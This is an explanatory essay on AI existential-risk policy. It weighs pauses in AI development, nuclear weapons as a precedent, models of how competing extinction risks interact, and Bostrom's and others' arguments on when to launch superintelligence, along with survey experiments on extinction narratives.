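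Outsiders can't easily check this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

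Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland thinks would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up.

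Amodei and Lifland both think that very powerful AI could arrive soon, but they disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Amodei opposes stopping because he believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland wants to prevent the development of AI that could cause an existential catastrophe until researchers know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, which he expects to take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

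The main argument against a company stopping alone is that less careful rivals would carry on. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this by supposing that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic stays in the race and 60% if it leaves, so leaving would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. But this assumes that nobody else follows. If the chance of disaster would fall to 5% if the rivals stopped too, Anthropic would reduce the overall risk by stopping as long as this had more than about a 57% chance of persuading them to stop.

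## Does one near-term threat change the importance of another?

A government that slows AI down still has to deal with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and any other threats that may arise in the next few decades. These dangers could be evidence about AI, or could kill everyone before AI does. AI might also help prevent them, and they compete with AI for money and attention.

### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

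About twenty years after the first atomic test, the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them. Because these weapons put civilisation at risk, nobody can still argue, as someone could have before 1945, that no invention has ever done so and the next one probably won't either.

Nuclear weapons also show how long it can take to understand a danger. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war. Paul Crutzen and the chemist John Birks discovered this effect in the early 1980s, almost four decades after the first nuclear test. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) includes Birks's account of the discovery.

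Experts dispute how bad a nuclear war would be. The Earth scientists Brian Toon and Alan Robock compare possible human extinction from nuclear war with the end of the dinosaurs. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists are divided even about the effects on the climate. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), a study ordered by the US Congress, traces the consequences from the explosions to society. It found the greatest uncertainty in how much would burn, how much smoke that would produce, and how people would respond, and these uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that nuclear war worries him more than AI doom, but his team judged that a single nuclear winter was unlikely to cause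 extinction.

The precedent is therefore better evidence that an invention can threaten civilisation than that one can kill everybody. Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of the difference. Freitas-Groff's list implied about ten kinds of threatening invention. If nuclear weapons are the only kind so far that has given people the power to destroy civilisation, the chance that the next kind will do so is (1 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 17%. If none had, it would be 1/12, or about 8%. The precedent doubles this estimate but doesn't raise the estimate for extinction, because none of the ten has caused extinction.

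People who give a p(doom) today already know about nuclear weapons, so their starting estimates probably take that precedent into account, and raising the estimates because of it would count it twice. A new nuclear crisis would be no reason to think AI more dangerous unless it changed how people used AI, for example by persuading governments to let AI control their missiles.

People also disagree about how similar the two technologies are. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, regards AI as a roughly normal science that is dangerous in the way physics and biology are, though perhaps more so, but notes that physical controls may work less well because AI has no real equivalent of uranium, a scarce material that governments can guard. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that if people permanently lost control to an AI,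 it would have unlimited time to kill them. The chance that some people would survive a single nuclear war therefore offers only limited reassurance about AI.

### When another danger might strike first

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction this century, another threat has a 20% chance, and the two are independent. Humanity survives only if it escapes both, so its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Removing the AI risk raises this to 80%. The gain is 8 percentage points instead of 10, because in a fifth of cases the other threat would have killed everyone anyway.

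If AI has probability a of causing extinction and the other threat has probability b, removing the AI risk adds a(1 − b) to the chance of survival. The other threat has to be very likely before it greatly reduces this benefit. If a is 10%, removing the AI risk adds 5 percentage points when b is 50% and 1 point when b is 90%. If AI would kill everyone in 2040 and the other threat would do so in 2090, preventing the first catastrophe would also give people fifty more years, even if nobody prevented the second.

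Progress against one danger makes progress against the other more valuable. Removing only the AI risk adds 8 points and removing only the other adds 18, but removing both adds 28, which is more than the combined 26. Someone who expects governments to prevent nuclear war therefore has slightly more reason to work on AI risk, and someone who has given up on preventing it has less.

### Why a higher risk may not make prevention more valuable

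The same reasoning applies to dangers in later centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists ignoring this background risk among the common errors in valuing the prevention of extinction. He had already worked out the consequences in a model that he took from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, supposes that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then:

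v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. Their chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If they survive, they get this century, worth v, and the expected future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so the gain is:

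fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving it is worth the same whether it is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries, so the reduction is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only 1 point, but survival is worth fifty centuries because later centuries are safer too, so this reduction is also worth half a century.

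If we measure the reduction in percentage points, it is worth less the higher we think the risk is. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points, as in Gowers's calculation, is worth 50 years when r is 0.2% but six months when r is 20%.

Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than v, the value of a century of life for all humanity. That is an enormous benefit, but very small reductions in risk no longer look important. If 8 billion people are alive throughout the century, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth about ten months of one person's life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

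These values are higher if the future is better than the present, but a pessimistic estimate of risk then lowers them more. Suppose a century N centuries from now is worth N² times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times as much as this century if r is 20%, and almost 50,000 times as much if r is 0.2%.

### The time of perils

Many people who fear extinction think humanity is in what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. They expect that if humanity survives this period, the risk will fall to a low level and stay there.

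Let the dangerous period last N centuries, including this one, and let V be the value of the safe future after it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is never more than v. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of reaching safety. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20%.

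| Risk per century after the dangerous period | It lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

If the risk never fell, the same reduction would be worth 0.1 centuries. Prevention is hugely valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

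Thorstad doubts that both will happen. Pessimists think that new technology has made the present dangerous, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. He considers three reasons to expect safety anyway:

- Humanity may become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and argues that the likely improvements are too small. Several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them with everyone else would give their governments at most twenty times as many people to protect.
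- Richer societies may spend more on safety. The economic model behind this hope, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats consumption as the source of the risk, but pessimists mostly blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their money in the best possible way.
- People may settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural extinction risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. An AI that had taken over the Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars.

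These are good reasons not to take the time of perils for granted, but it can matter even to someone who doubts it. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to a two-century dangerous period followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, and a 90% chance to a risk of 20% per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries, seventeen times what it would be worth if she ruled out the time of perils. Nearly all of this value comes from a hypothesis she thinks is probably false and from people who may live thousands of years from now, so anyone who distrusts the reasoning in Pascal's mugging may distrust this calculation too.

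The dispute has little bearing on measures that are worth their cost for people alive today, as Thorstad acknowledges.

### Can AI pay for its own risk?

Thorstad defers discussion of the possibility that a superintelligent AI could make people safer by managing the other dangers itself. If it did, refusing to build AI would also lead to deaths.

Suppose the other threat again has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and AI would halve it. Without AI, the chance of survival is 80%. If AI's own risk is a, the chance of survival with it is (1 − a) × 0.9. Building AI improves the odds only if:

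(1 − a) × 0.9 > 0.8

a < 1/9 ≈ 11%

The limit depends almost entirely on how large the other threat is. If that threat is 1%, halving it justifies an AI risk of only about 0.5%. By Ord's estimate, preventing every natural extinction would justify an AI risk of no more than one in 10,000. If AI raised the other threat from 20% to 25% by making biological weapons easier to build, building AI would lower the chance of survival even if it had no other dangers.

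The online essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that society should never risk extinction for benefits such as wealth or cures, because a society that keeps taking such risks will eventually die out. After a hundred separate 1% risks, for instance, the chance of survival is about 37%. But the essay makes a similar exception for an AI that would lower the total risk. A commenter adds that a successful AI might end the series of risks by making humanity safe from then on. The same commenter thinks the risk of literal extinction from anything else is "vanishingly small" for the foreseeable future, so humanity has time to pause AI for decades while researchers work on safety.

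How long it should wait depends on how quickly AI becomes safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the falling risk of launching AI against the accumulating risk from everything else, and finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble. In a simple version, AI's risk starts at p and falls at a rate s, other threats cause extinction at a rate h per year, and a safe launch ends them. The chance of survival if people wait t years is:

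e^(−ht) × (1 − pe^(−st))

This is highest when AI's remaining risk has fallen to h/(h + s). Suppose AI's risk starts at 10% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, which makes s about 0.105. The best delay varies enormously:

| What people risk while they wait | Chance per year | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes | 0.001% | 66 years | 0.01% |
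| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 22 years | 0.9% |
| Extinction from other causes | 1% | 16 months | 8.7% |
| Their own deaths from any cause | 2.5% | none | 10% |

The commenter's view belongs near the top row. In the last row, the loss from waiting is the ordinary death of people now alive, which is the loss Bostrom counts.

### Bostrom's case against a long delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die within decades if medicine stays much as it is.

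He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 97%

The conclusion doesn't require success in medicine to be certain. If a superintelligence that spared us had only a 10% chance of achieving this and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the limit would still be about 77%. But if it added just 20 years to everyone's life, the limit would fall to 33%.

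Bostrom then lets people wait for AI to become safer. If they wait a year, they lose about 2.4% of their expected remaining life. When the risk starts at 10%, as in the table, that year lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point, so they should launch at once. If the risk started at 50% and fell by the same proportion each year, they should wait about nine years. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, while expecting life after superintelligence to be much better shortens it.

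His more detailed models often favour reaching the necessary capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most when they can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly run pause could push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries. If chips kept improving during the pause, lifting it could cause a sudden and dangerous jump in capability.

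Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people care about. Bostrom says that he considers only people alive now. In an online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that this analysis "might never get done". Leaving out future generations greatly changes how long one should wait. With the same AI risk and the same progress in safety, someone who wants humanity to survive should wait 22 years if other extinction risks are 0.1% a year, while someone who counts only the life expectancy of existing people shouldn't wait at all.

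Häggström also doubts that people want what is good for them according to the calculation. He guesses that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does test a preference for avoiding risk, which lengthens some delays, but his 97% limit depends on valuing 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40, and few people would bet their lives on those terms.

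Häggström's strongest objection is about consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation and bears most of the risk, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would put everyone at risk. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom's analysis suggests that people would disagree about an early launch, because the old and sick have less to lose from it than the young and healthy.

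### Competition for attention

Even if two dangers are independent, a government has only so much money and time to spend on them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that making extinction by AI a global priority would draw attention away from surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs, as well as from nuclear war and pandemics. They don't want research on extinction to stop, but they think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely and that people would see warning signs first, such as an economy that could run without human workers.

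Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies to a similar complaint in a *Nature* editorial. Like Rudner, he holds that higher stakes lower the bar for taking a danger seriously. He also sees no reason to choose between present and future risks, since good regulation of AI has to deal with both. This is a good argument against dismissing extinction, but it doesn't settle how much of a limited budget should go to preventing it. The right share depends on the size of the risk and on what the money would achieve. A programme that removes a hundredth of a 10% risk does less for survival than one that removes a tenth of a 2% risk.

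Researchers can more easily test whether talk of extinction distracts the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

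Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
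|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The earlier figure for capability comes from the first experiment, and the other two come from the second. Only the 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance. Critics of extinction talk would predict such a fall, but it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

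This is fairly good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could score both highly, while a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. To find out whether extinction crowds out other problems in politics, researchers would have to track budgets, laws and the time officials spend on each problem.

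The risk of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to draw much of it away from other problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to win public support for regulating AI, argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action. They find that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, people who want stricter rules because they fear extinction may win more support by talking about present harms.

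Policies can still conflict. Richards and colleagues point out that restricting the release of AI models might make a rogue AI less likely but also protect monopolies and make the technology harder for outsiders to examine. Gyges worries that campaigning for a complete ban makes it harder to win support for safety tests and rules about releasing models. Other measures reduce several dangers at once. For example, keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions makes an accidental nuclear war less likely, whether the AI is highly capable or faulty.
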